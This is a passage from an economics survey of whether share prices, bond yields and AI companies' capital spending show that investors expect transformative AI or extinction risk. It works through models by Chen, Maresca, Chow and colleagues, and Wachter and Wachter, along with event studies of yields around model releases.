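Shares in AI companies could outperform the average share if those companies took a growing part of the economy's profits, but the companies might not. The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, that most of the gains from truly fundamental innovations go to people other than the owners of capital. He uses Gutenberg, who did not become a billionaire, as an example. If competing labs sell similar AI at close to cost, their customers get most of the benefit.

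Even large profits might not reach today's shareholders. The winner could be a private company whose shares the public can't buy, or one that doesn't exist yet. A listed company may have to sell new shares to pay for its data centres. If that doubles its share count, its profits must more than double before existing shareholders gain. Governments could tax the profits heavily or seize a company whose technology became powerful enough. Some labs have promised to limit investors' returns or to give away very large profits.

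Extinction risk lowers share prices. In the example with γ at 1, a yearly extinction risk of 1% reduces the ratio of price to next year's dividend from 33 to 25. Investors who expected powerful AI to bring both large profits and a serious risk of extinction might pay the same for shares as investors who expected nothing unusual. However, expecting large profits and expecting a serious risk of extinction would both raise bond yields.

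### How uncertainty about growth raises share prices

High share prices don't have to mean that investors expect high growth on average. Pástor and Veronesi's model of technological revolutions rests partly on the idea that uncertainty about growth can make shares more valuable. They had already applied that idea to technology shares in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006).

The effect is large when growth might come close to the discount rate. In the earlier example, with a discount rate of 7% and certain growth of 3%, a share was worth 25 times next year's dividend. Suppose instead that growth is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, so expected growth is still 3%. The share is worth 16.7 times the dividend in the first case and 50 times in the second, for an average of 33. If growth is equally likely to be 0% or 6%, which also gives expected growth of 3%, the average is 57.

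These numbers exaggerate the effect, because no company grows at 6% forever while the discount rate stays at 7%. The effect is smaller over a limited period. Even so, Pástor and Veronesi calculated that enough uncertainty could justify the NASDAQ's valuation at its peak in 2000. The required uncertainty was high, but it was consistent with the large daily swings in technology shares at the time.

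AI companies could therefore have high valuations even if investors think ordinary growth is most likely, as long as they can't rule out enormous growth. Prices could also fall sharply just because the uncertainty ended. If investors learned that growth would be exactly 3%, the share priced at 57 times its dividend would drop to 25 times, even though their average forecast was already 3%.

Greater uncertainty can raise AI share prices while lowering bond yields. If the uncertainty concerns the whole economy, people save more as a precaution, which lowers safe interest rates. A rise in AI share prices alongside a fall in yields therefore doesn't necessarily mean that bond and share investors disagree about AI.

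### AI shares as insurance against AI

Investors might also buy shares in AI companies as insurance, because those companies would profit if AI took over the investors' jobs. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this kind of insurance. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote a page and a half of specifications, and AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 produced the model, the calculations and nearly all the text. Chen chose the best of five drafts and corrected a few errors by hand.

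In the model, a typical household faces a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden jump in what AI can do. If one happens, total consumption rises by 50%, but the household's share of it halves, leaving the household 25% poorer. The rest goes to the owners of private AI companies, whose shares the household can't buy. If it could buy them, it could insure itself directly, and most of the extra demand for listed AI shares would disappear.

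Listed AI shares are imperfect insurance against a singularity. Listed AI companies pay 15% of all dividends at first and 32% after one singularity. Because total dividends also rise by half, AI companies' dividends grow 3.2-fold, while other companies' grow only 1.2-fold. With the risk aversion that Chen assumes (a γ of 4), an extra dollar is worth about three times as much to the household after a singularity as it would be without one.

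The table gives the ratios of share prices to yearly dividends under these assumptions. The last three columns assume that a singularity has a 20% chance of ending in extinction.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares, no extinction risk | Other shares, no extinction risk | AI premium (ratio) | AI shares, 20% extinction risk | Other shares, 20% extinction risk | AI premium (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
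| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 | 10.2 | 9.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.2% | 11.5 | 10.1 | 1.1 | 11.0 | 9.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 | 13.8 | 10.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.8% | 21.2 | 12.3 | 1.7 | 17.4 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| 1.0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

A 1% yearly chance of AGI is enough to make AI shares twice as expensive as other shares, relative to dividends. Extinction risk narrows the gap because AI shares can't insure a household that doesn't survive. Only the comparison between AI shares and other shares is informative, because the price-dividend ratios themselves are unrealistic. A ratio of about 10 means that shares pay a tenth of their price in dividends every year.

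In the model, a possible singularity also lowers interest rates, whereas applying the formula r = ρ + γg + δ to total growth would imply a rise. With the same settings and no extinction risk, the safe one-year rate is 12.8% if a singularity is impossible and 10.4% if its yearly chance is 1%. The household that sets the price of bonds saves more because it would lose from a singularity, even though the economy as a whole would gain.

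Chen's result depends on assumptions that nobody has tested. The effect would be weaker if workers expected generous government transfers, or if the people who feared displacement didn't own many shares. Chen also warns that another result in the paper, about households blocking AI development, is incorrect as written, but the table doesn't depend on it. The idea of AI shares as insurance is useful mainly because it explains how their prices could be high even if investors weren't hopeful.

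### A race to be rich before AGI arrives

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that when transformative AI arrives, it does all the work that people did before, and the wages go to whoever controls it. The richer a household is when AI arrives, the more of this AI labour it controls. In the main version of the model, a household that is 10% richer than another controls 10% more AI labour.

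This gives everyone a reason to accumulate wealth in advance. But households start out identical and all save the same amount, so they give up consumption and end up with the shares they would have had anyway.

Saving usually lowers interest rates, but here the rate rises because only productive capital, such as machines and buildings, counts towards a household's future share of AI labour. Someone who lends money instead of buying capital gives up part of that share, so lenders demand a high interest rate as compensation.

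Maresca took the probabilities of AI's arrival from two sources, the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting platform Metaculus, and assumed that productivity would grow by 30% a year afterwards. These are the interest rates in the first year:

| Source of probabilities | One-year rate, no race | One-year rate, with race | 30-year rate, no race | 30-year rate, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
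| Cotra | 3.05% | 9.85% | 7.21% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus | 3.07% | 16.34% | 5.66% | 12.47% |

Without the race, expectations of AI affect long-term rates far more than one-year rates, as Chow and colleagues argue. With the race, one-year rates rise from about 3% to between 10% and 16%. Making wealth even more important adds relatively little, with the one-year rate under the Metaculus probabilities reaching 18.51% if small differences in wealth lead to much larger differences in control of AI.

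The model exaggerates how people would respond. Households begin by saving about 80% of everything the economy produces, which Maresca admits is extreme. The model also assumes that saving doesn't affect when AI arrives, although in reality savings would help to pay for data centres and might bring that date forward.

A more serious weakness is that the model doesn't count bonds as wealth when it allocates AI labour. If a dollar in bonds secured as much AI labour as a dollar in machines, lenders would need no special compensation, and the interest rate would equal the return on capital, which falls as households build up more capital. The race might still happen, but it would tend to lower interest rates. It is hard to see why someone with $1 million in government bonds would have less power to acquire AI than someone with $1 million in warehouses, so the rates of 10–16% look more like a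 demonstration of what is possible than a forecast.

### Objections to the interest-rate test

In Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, Nicholas Decker objects that economic growth can mean better or new goods as well as more of the same ones. If AI lets people buy only more food and clothing, an extra dollar will be worth less to them in the future. But if it leads to a treatment that adds twenty healthy years to their lives, they may want to save every dollar they can until it goes on sale. Expectations of AGI could then lower interest rates.

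Chow and colleagues accept that if new goods kept an extra dollar as valuable as ever, the prospect of fast growth would have no effect on interest rates, though the prospect of extinction would still raise them. The same is true if people care only about how much they consume compared with others, since growth that lifts everyone equally leaves nobody feeling richer. A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* replies that new goods have historically slowed the fall in the value of an extra dollar but haven't reversed it. This seems right for the past two centuries, when people gained antibiotics and air travel but still valued an extra dollar less as they grew richer. Much longer lives, which are among the things people most hope to get from AGI, could be an exception.

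Cowen raises another historical objection, that real interest rates seem to have fallen over the centuries even though some periods had rapid productivity growth. But old rates are hard to compare with modern ones. Governments used to default more often, so part of the decline probably reflects safer borrowers. Growth of 30% a year would also be so far outside past experience that it could overwhelm whatever caused the decline. Despite his doubts, Cowen predicted in a newspaper column that AI will push real rates up "for a considerable period of time".

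The extinction half of the argument requires people to spend more when they think the world may end, and many people doubt that anyone behaves this way. Someone who borrows heavily and then survives has to repay the loan, so it may seem wiser to plan for survival, since the plan won't matter if the world ends.

A small calculation shows why the response might be weak. Suppose someone with γ equal to 1 has $100 to divide between this decade and the next, with a zero interest rate and no impatience. If survival is certain, they should spend $50 in each. With a 10% chance of extinction between the decades, they should spend about $52.60 in the first and $47.40 in the second. But this change benefits them only as much as a 0.14% increase in spending would, so most people wouldn't bother. With a 50% chance of extinction, they should spend two-thirds of the money in the first decade, and the benefit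 is equivalent to a spending increase of nearly 6%.

Evidence about individual risk of death gives some support to the argument. Chow and colleagues cite research in Malawi which found that people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. However, much of this evidence concerns schooling and farm investment rather than financial savings. People who expect to die young may also still save for their children, a motive that extinction would remove.

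Chow and colleagues also reply that households don't need to think about extinction if professional investors do. Bond traders who expected rates to rise could sell bonds now, which would push yields up. This argument works for growth, because rates would rise visibly as the growth approached. It is less convincing for sudden extinction, because a trader can profit only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the money.

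The most damaging objection to the test is that the gains from AI could be unequal. If AI makes a few thousand people very rich and leaves everyone else insecure, most people have good reason to save more, which would push interest rates down. Chow and colleagues reply that rich people have more influence on prices, so interest rates would mostly reflect their choices. They add that AI could hardly raise growth to 30% a year without benefiting people throughout the economy.

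The first reply is weaker than it looks. A worker and an owner of AI companies might both have γ equal to 1 and ρ at 1%, and expect their consumption to grow by 2% next year. At an interest rate of about 3%, neither would want to borrow or lend. If there is instead a 5% chance that AI arrives next year, halves the worker's consumption and triples the owner's, the worker would be willing to lend at rates as low as −2%, while the owner would be willing to borrow at up to 6.5%. If the owner can borrow freely, the rate settles between the two. But if the owner can't easily borrow against AI profits that don't exist yet, the rate falls towards −2%, because it then depends mostly on the worker, who wants to save more.

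Maresca has since built a model around this possibility and reached the opposite conclusion to the wealth-race paper. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%, and the equity risk premium rises from 6% to more than 20%. Workers who can't invest in risky assets save desperately to protect themselves against losing their wages, as Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* explains. Maresca says the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". That range runs from roughly 0% to 16%, so we can infer little from an observed rate without knowing who expects to gain from AI and whether they can borrow.

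Evidence on saving can help narrow the range. If fear of displacement were holding interest rates down, households should be saving unusually large amounts. But the American saving rate was near a historic low in 2026, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026). Low saving alone doesn't show that Americans expected AGI to make them rich, since rising share prices had already made many of them wealthier.

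## Evidence from bond yields

Economists can look for signs that AGI is priced in, either in the level of long-term real yields or in how yields move when news about AI arrives. The level gives little sign that investors expect AGI soon. Yields seem to fall around the release of new AI models, whereas the standard theory predicts that they should rise.

### The 2023 argument from low yields

In January 2023, six weeks after the launch of ChatGPT, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, pointed out that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. The 30-year TIPS yield was then about 1.5%. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or financial markets were radically underestimating how soon it would come. ("EMH" is the efficient-market hypothesis.)

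This argument works only if expected growth raises real interest rates, and earlier studies had found a weak or even negative link. Chow and colleagues suspected that those studies had measured real rates badly because they had to estimate what inflation investors expected. Inflation-linked bonds avoid this problem, so they compared year-end yields on such bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with economic growth over the next 10, 15 or 20 years. Higher yields tended to come before faster growth. They found a similar pattern in 89 countries when they estimated real rates by subtracting professional inflation forecasts from ordinary bond yields.

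Such a correlation could have other causes, so they also studied changes in long-term growth forecasts. They looked at bursts of valuable patents too, because these should raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to interest rates. Both tests supported the link. The June 2026 version of their paper again finds that medium-term real rates rise with both expected and actual growth, according to *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025).

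Inflation-linked bonds provide little evidence at long horizons. American bond data start in 1999 and the growth figures end in 2022, so the United States provides only about four observations at the 20-year horizon, and these cover nearly the same two decades. None of the four countries has sustained growth close to 10% a year, so applying the results to explosive growth means extrapolating far beyond the data.

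The effect on yields also depends on the size of the link, γ. If γ is about 0.5, as their growth forecasts suggest, expecting growth of 4% instead of 2% would raise real yields by only one percentage point, whereas expecting 30% would raise them by 14 points.

### Real yields since then

The 30-year TIPS yield was as low as −0.44% in November 2021, according to Multpl's *30 Year Real Interest Rate*. It reached 2.31% on 21 November 2024, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, and averaged 2.58% in December 2025 and 2.66% in April 2026.

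The 30-year TIPS yield then rose faster. Real Investment Advice's *Three Percent Real TIPS Yields* (2026) puts it at 3.05% in mid-July, the highest since the US government resumed selling 30-year TIPS in 2010. A 30-year TIPS auction on 20 August produced a yield of 2.973%, the highest at such an auction in nearly 25 years, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). Ten-year TIPS yields also rose, from 1.843% at an auction in November 2025 to 2.50% at one in July 2026.

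Ordinary government bond yields kept rising into the autumn. Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Rises to 5.480% This Week* (2026) reports that the 30-year yield peaked at 5.664% on 5 October and was 5.48% on 13 November, 0.65 points higher than at the start of the year. At the start of the year, the 30-year TIPS yield was about 2.25 points below the ordinary yield, a gap that roughly measures expected inflation. If the gap was still the same in mid-November, the 30-year real yield was about 3.2%, more than double its level in January 2023.

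### Why yields rose

Part of the rise happened before 2026. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, studied it by estimating the natural rate of interest, which is the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. They used bond prices and four statistical models that try to remove the extra return investors want for holding long-term bonds. The average estimate rose by 116 basis points between its low in 2020 or 2021 and September 2025.

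They then added up the changes that occurred within three-day windows around different kinds of news.

| Days included | Average change in the natural rate (basis points) |
|---|---|
| All days | +116 |
| Around 52 events affecting the US government budget | +23 |
| Around 26 dates of AI model releases | −28 |
| Around Federal Reserve meetings | −23 |

The natural rate rose by about 144 basis points on days with none of this news, if we ignore overlaps between the windows. Budget news accounts for at most a fifth of the total rise, and AI releases and Federal Reserve meetings account for none of it. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle. Investors may absorb news about debt or AI gradually, through company results and rumours, in which case short windows would miss much of its effect. The data also end before the sharp rise of 2026.

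Commentators have offered several explanations for that later rise. Tipswatch mainly blames a burst of inflation. Higher inflation raises real yields when the central bank responds by raising its own rate faster than inflation. In theory this should affect long-term real yields only slightly, because the central bank will eventually reverse course. Nagel (2026) argues in *Leaning Against Inflation Experiences* that they react more because people who have lived through high inflation expect more of it, the central bank keeps real rates high in response, and investors don't foresee the reversal. Long-term real rates then move about as much as short-term ones, which fits data from the United States, Germany, Britain and Japan.

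Inflation alone doesn't explain the timing, however. Ehsan (2026) points out in *The 10-Year Yield Just Broke Its 2007 Peak* that the ten-year yield had passed its 2007 peak by 1 October even though inflation had cooled. In July, Axios' *The bond market's new bet on interest rates* (2026) had reported the argument that falling energy prices were removing a threat to consumer spending, and that a stronger economy supports real yields. This could explain the rise. But if both rising and falling energy prices can push up real yields, energy prices can explain almost any outcome.

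Government debt could also explain the rise in yields. In *Dollar Downgrade*, Rogoff reasons that if investors expected the government to inflate its debt away, ordinary yields would have risen much more than TIPS yields. That doesn't seem to have happened, so he thinks investors have become less willing to hold long-term American debt. Christensen and Rudebusch's figures are consistent with this. The ordinary ten-year yield rose by about 65 basis points in total around budget news, far more than the natural rate, which suggests that most of the increase was extra compensation for holding long-term bonds. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

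The AI boom may also have raised yields by increasing companies' demand for capital. Richmond (2026), in *30-Year Treasury Yield Hits Highest Level Since 2007*, blames both AI spending and federal deficits. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, has modestly raised an estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity, and expects AI to increase investment and reduce household saving. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, has instead called AI "structurally disinflationary" because it lowers production costs. In that view, the central bank can keep real rates lower without causing inflation.

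Higher growth expectations are the least supported explanation for the rise in real rates. Haver Analytics, a data company, finds that forecasters have repeatedly raised their predictions of the Federal Reserve's rate but still expect it to drift back down. If they expected a lasting boom in growth, they would be more likely to expect rates to stay high. Real rates have also risen outside the United States. This counts against purely American explanations, but less so against AI borrowing, because American companies compete for savings worldwide.

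Inflation, the central bank's response to it and government debt probably explain more of the 2026 rise in yields than AI does. AI borrowing may have contributed, but none of this evidence shows how much.

### Whether the 2023 inference still holds

When the Mercatus Center interviewed Halperin in March 2026, the 30-year real rate was 2.75%. Halperin described this as the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the normal historical range, and far below what it would be if investors shared the beliefs about AI common in San Francisco.

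The rise since March doesn't change this. Chow and colleagues calculate that a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years would add 6.5 percentage points to the 30-year rate, twice the entire rate in November 2026. So it is unlikely that most investors expected explosive growth or extinction within a decade, unless fear of losing out to AI was holding rates down. In Maresca's model of unequal gains, faster growth slightly lowers yields at every maturity, even if companies adopt AI very quickly, according to the abstract on Marginal Revolution.

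The broader claim, that markets weren't expecting transformative AI in the next 30 years, was always too strong. In the same calculation, a 20% chance by 2043 adds only 1.1 percentage points. The 30-year real yield has risen by more than that since January 2023, so investors could have come to believe in a chance of this size. But the other explanations could easily account for the whole rise.

### How yields move around AI releases

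Andrews and Farboodi asked whether yields change when a lab releases a new model. They studied government bonds because the payments do not depend on AI. If bond prices move, investors have probably changed how they value future money, whereas share prices can also move because investors have changed their profit forecasts.

The July 2026 version of the paper covers 30 model release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, the labs that most consistently ranked near the top of a public leaderboard. On average, yields fell by more than ten basis points at some maturities and stayed lower for at least 30 trading days, or about six weeks. The falls mostly began 10 to 15 trading days before the release.

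Many releases came close together, so a simple average counts some days several times. The main analysis therefore assumes that each release has the same effect and that the effects of different releases add up:

change in yield on day t = sum of αⱼ over all nearby releases + other news

Here j is the number of trading days from the release to day t, and αⱼ is the usual change in yield on that day. A day that falls five days after one release and twelve days before another gets α₅ + α₋₁₂. The total effect is the sum of the α's from 30 days before a release to 30 days after it. A narrower version uses 15 days on each side.

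### Could the falls be chance?

Yields move all the time, so some falls are to be expected around any 30 dates. Andrews and Farboodi used two main tests to judge whether the falls they found were unusually large.

The permutation test replaces the real release dates with random ones, keeping the same number in each year, and repeats the calculation 5,000 times. If few random sets of dates produce a change as extreme as the real dates do, chance is an unlikely explanation. The test assumes that labs choose their release dates independently, but a lab may well rush out a model because a rival has just released one.

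The time-shift test allows for this. It keeps the real release dates but slides the whole record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days, then checks whether the fall in yields is unusually large at the true alignment. It needs many months of data after each release, so it leaves out models released after 7 July 2025.

Andrews and Farboodi also separated good news about AI progress from bad. They used a Metaculus question about when a single AI system will pass a demanding Turing test, show general robotic abilities and do well on tests of knowledge. The median forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13.

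The table gives a p-value for each group of releases, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if releases had no effect on yields. A common standard is to take a result seriously if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-values in the table are already adjusted for the number of bonds tested, because testing many bonds makes a striking result more likely to occur by chance.

| Releases | Days on each side | Permutation test | Time-shift test |
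|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All 30 | 30 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 with earlier AGI forecasts | 15 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| 17 with earlier AGI forecasts | 30 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 with later AGI forecasts | 15 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| 13 with later AGI forecasts | 30 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

The evidence is fairly good for the shorter window but weak for the longer one, especially when all releases are included. The split by forecasts is more persuasive. In the shorter window, yields also tended to fall further when the forecast moved further towards the present, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for ten-year TIPS. The correlation was only 0.22 in the longer window, which could easily be chance.

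The pattern held in several other checks. GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model were released on 14 March 2023, four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which had sent investors rushing into government bonds, so that date could have skewed the results. Leaving out that date, or any other single date, made little difference, although leaving out certain combinations of two or three removed statistical significance. For the 17 releases with earlier forecasts, the falls in long-term yields remained after controlling for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

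But Nvidia's shares and the wider American stock market showed no consistent response. It is strange that news about AI would move the world's largest bond market without moving the share price of the main supplier of AI chips. Share prices can reflect offsetting effects, so the lack of a consistent stock response doesn't refute the bond result, but it is a good reason for caution.

### The size and direction of the effect

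To infer investors' beliefs from the falls in yields, Andrews and Farboodi used a model in which everyone shares the gains and losses from AI. They looked at the real interest rates that bond yields imply for lending between ten and twenty years ahead. These rates fell by an average of 0.098 percentage points around AI releases, compared with other dates.

In the formula r = ρ + γg + δ, either slower expected growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome could cause a 0.098-point fall in r. An extreme outcome means either extinction or such abundance that money no longer mattered. With γ at 2, either expected yearly growth would have to fall by 0.049 points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have to fall by 0.098 points.

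The direction surprised people because, in the standard theory, news that brings AGI closer raises yields. The paper's first version appeared in 2025 and covered releases in 2023 and 2024. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) responded to the question in the paper's title with "No". In the July 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi lean towards yes, arguing that investors wouldn't react to AI releases at all if they didn't take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

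The estimates are too large to take literally. Added up over 30 releases, they imply that expected yearly growth fell by 1.47 percentage points. If investors began by expecting 2%, they would have ended up expecting about 0.5%, during an investment boom. Alternatively, they imply that the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by 2.93 percentage points. That chance would then have been at least 2.93% in November 2022, or about 59% over thirty years. It would have added nearly three points to a long-term real yield that was only about 1.5% soon afterwards.

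Bond prices give another reason to doubt that a falling risk of extinction is the whole explanation. If everyone is dead, ordinary and inflation-linked bonds (TIPS) are equally worthless, so a change in that risk should affect both prices in the same proportion. But ordinary long-term bonds gained more than TIPS around the releases, which suggests that investors also came to expect lower inflation. Lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation either, since TIPS yields fell as well.

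### Other reasons good AI news could lower yields

The falls in yields are easiest to explain by dropping the assumption that everyone shares the gains from AI. Good AI news could then lower yields while raising expected growth, either because insecure workers buy more safe bonds, as in Maresca's model, or because the rich save much of their gains, as in Caballero's. Both explanations imply that people save more, but Christensen and Rudebusch found no support for this in saving rates.

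In *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, the investment firm PIMCO suggests that precautionary saving against an uncertain future is another cause. Andrews and Farboodi found little evidence of this. Uncertainty about the growth rate compounds over time, so it should lower yields more for distant years than for nearer ones, and they found no such pattern. However, their test concerns uncertainty about the economy as a whole, so it could miss people's fears about their own jobs.

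A third explanation is that AI could make US government debt safer. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue that if AI speeds up growth, tax revenue will rise and investors will accept a lower yield on the debt. If so, the price of insurance against a US default should fall around AI releases, but it barely moved. The gap between corporate and government bond yields should also widen, because corporate bonds would look riskier by comparison. It didn't widen around releases that brought AGI forecasts forward, though AI news could also make the companies safer, which would hide the change.

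None of these accounts explains why yields fell after good news but didn't rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news wasn't actually bad. They checked a second Metaculus question, on whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040. The forecast probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 releases when AGI forecasts moved earlier, and by 0.5 points around the other 13. But forecasters already put the probability above 95% by late 2023, so almost all of this evidence comes from the first few releases.

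### Opposite movements after open-weight releases

Nearly all the models in Andrews and Farboodi's sample are closed, meaning the lab keeps the model on its own computers and charges for access. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. The resulting sample has 23 open and 24 closed models.

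Long-term yields fell by roughly ten basis points around the median closed release, much as before, but rose by roughly ten around the median open one. When Björkegren combined the two groups, the effect was close to zero. The difference between open and closed releases was one of the more reliable results, but the rise after open releases was harder to distinguish from the general trend in yields.

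This fits the idea that investors care who gets the gains. Closed models might concentrate profits in a few companies, while open ones might spread the benefits more widely. Companies might also borrow more to run open models on their own hardware, which would push yields up. But in Björkegren's larger sample, it made no meaningful difference whether AGI forecasts had moved earlier or later, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's results. Forecasts also moved in similar ways around open and closed releases. The fall in yields after closed releases is therefore hard to interpret as a reaction to AI progress in general.

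When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, yields still fell around the releases that brought AGI forecasts forward, but the statistical evidence was weaker.

### Overlapping releases and early leaks

Each window includes the 30 trading days on either side of a release, so the 30 windows cover 1,830 days if we count overlaps separately. The sample contains about 800 trading days, so an average day belongs to more than two windows. In 2025, when there were 16 releases, an average day belonged to about four. That leaves few days outside any window for comparison, and the analysis depends heavily on the assumption that every release has the same effect. A minor update and a major advance probably have different effects, in which case the method can attribute one release's effect to another.

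Christensen and Rudebusch reduce this problem by using three-day windows, and they also found that yields fell. The ordinary ten-year yield fell by a total of about 99 basis points over the 75 days in their AI windows, while it rose by about 325 over all other days since January 2020. Most of these results had p-values between 0.05 and 0.10, which meets only a looser standard of significance. The dates are also open to dispute, since Christensen and Rudebusch place Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in December 2024, seven weeks earlier than Andrews and Farboodi do.

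Short windows miss news that leaks early. The evaluation group METR had access to GPT-4.5 a week before its release, and British and American government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in advance. Leaks could explain why yields began to fall before the releases. A few testers seem unlikely to have moved the market for US government debt two or three weeks ahead, though rumours might have spread further. An unrelated event shortly before a release would look the same in the data. Andrews and Farboodi correctly reply that leaks before their window opens would only make the measured effect smaller, but this doesn't show that early movements inside the window came from leaks.

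An event study also measures changes in investors' beliefs rather than their level. Yields might move by a similar amount whether investors raised their estimate of the chance of AGI from 1% to 2% or from 30% to 31%. Andrews and Farboodi's sample ends in December 2025, before yields rose sharply. Model releases in 2026 would provide a better test, particularly if researchers chose the dates and window lengths before looking at the yields.

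## Evidence from share prices and company investment plans

Bond yields give little sign that investors expect AGI soon, but share prices and companies' investment plans make sense only if AI becomes very profitable. AI could do that without reaching AGI, and the companies that build AGI might not make large profits from it.

### From a share price to a growth rate

We can rearrange the earlier formula for a share with steadily growing dividends to find the growth that a price implies:

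growth = real bond yield + equity risk premium − dividend yield

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) calculate how fast dividends would have to grow to justify the price of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. In May 2026 the index had a dividend yield of 1.06% and 30-year TIPS yielded 2.7%. With a risk premium of 5%, dividends would have to grow by 6.6% a year after inflation, which the paper rounds to 7%.

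Dividends can't grow that fast forever unless the economy does too. If the economy grew by 2.5% a year, dividends would be about seven times as large relative to the economy after fifty years. If dividend growth instead dropped to 2.5% after twenty years, it would have to be 14.5% a year until then.

Nobody can observe the risk premium directly, and each percentage point added to the assumed premium raises the implied growth rate by one point. With a premium of 3% instead of 5%, the same share price implies growth of only 4.6%. A 3% premium is plausible, since the Federal Reserve's measure of the premium is near the bottom of its historical range.

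The calculation also ignores share buybacks, another way for companies to pay their shareholders. A company that buys back shares divides its future dividends among fewer shares, so dividends per share grow faster than its total payments. Wachter and Wachter treat 7% as the growth of total payments, which is too high if companies buy back more shares than they sell. Goldman Sachs expected companies to do so in 2026 despite record sales of new shares, according to Newsquawk's *Goldman Sachs sees earnings growth driving S&P 500 higher*.

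The table shows the effect of both changes, supposing that net buybacks are worth 1.5% of market value a year.

| Risk premium | Payments counted | Growth if it lasts for ever | Growth if it lasts 20 years, then falls to 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Dividends only | 6.6% | 14.5% |
| 3% | Dividends only | 4.6% | 10.1% |
| 5% | Dividends and net buybacks | 5.1% | 8.1% |
| 3% | Dividends and net buybacks | 3.1% | 4.1% |

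The same share prices yield both a figure of 14.5% annual growth for twenty years, which would be extraordinary, and one of 4.1%, which would need only a fairly good run of profits.

### What the spending implies

Wachter and Wachter's main method instead uses companies' spending to infer how much more productive the companies must expect AI to become, assuming they expect the spending at least to pay for itself. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle had combined capital expenditure of $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 total $755 billion, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027.

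In the model, investors require a real return of 15% a year and AI equipment loses 25% of its value each year. A dollar of equipment must therefore earn 40 cents a year. Each additional dollar earns less than the one before, so companies stop building when the last one earns 40 cents. If AI-sector productivity rises m-fold, the amount of equipment worth having also rises m-fold.

In 2022, spending of $155 billion just replaced the 25% that wore out, so the companies must have had $620 billion of equipment. To reach m times that amount, they have to spend 620(m − 1) on expansion and 155 on that year's replacements. They then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years, which costs another 465m. Total spending for 2024 to 2027 is $2,452 billion, so

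620(m − 1) + 155 + 465m = 2,452

which gives an m of about 2.7.

This number depends on rough inputs. None of the five companies has published formal guidance for 2027, and if spending stays at its 2026 level, m falls to 2.4. Some of the 2022 spending went on things like Amazon's warehouses. If half of the 2022 spending had nothing to do with AI, and that half stayed constant, m would be 4.4. The calculation also assumes that companies do all their catching up in the first year, but most of the spending comes late. In slides from May 2026, Wachter and Wachter calculate that later catching up would raise m to between 3.4 and 5.0. But companies may be building partly for advances that haven't happened yet, in which case m is too high.

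"Productivity" is also a slightly misleading name for m, because m includes the amount of labour the sector uses. An AI sector with 2.7 times as many workers, each no more productive than before, would justify the same investment, but the economy would gain less because many of those workers would have left other jobs.

Wachter and Wachter suppose that productivity has a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold jump in 2029 and again in 2030, which gives three scenarios.

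| Scenario | Probability | Further jumps | GDP added by AI by 2030 | AI sector's share of output | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 25% | 0 | 5.4% | 8% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 50% | 1 | 19.7% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 25% | 2 | 58.2% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

Wachter and Wachter chose the probabilities rather than estimating them from the spending data, and used 50% because it represents maximum uncertainty about whether a jump happens. The spending therefore supports only the moderate scenario, and the other two show what would follow if the same thing happened again. Even the moderate gain is large compared with economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years.

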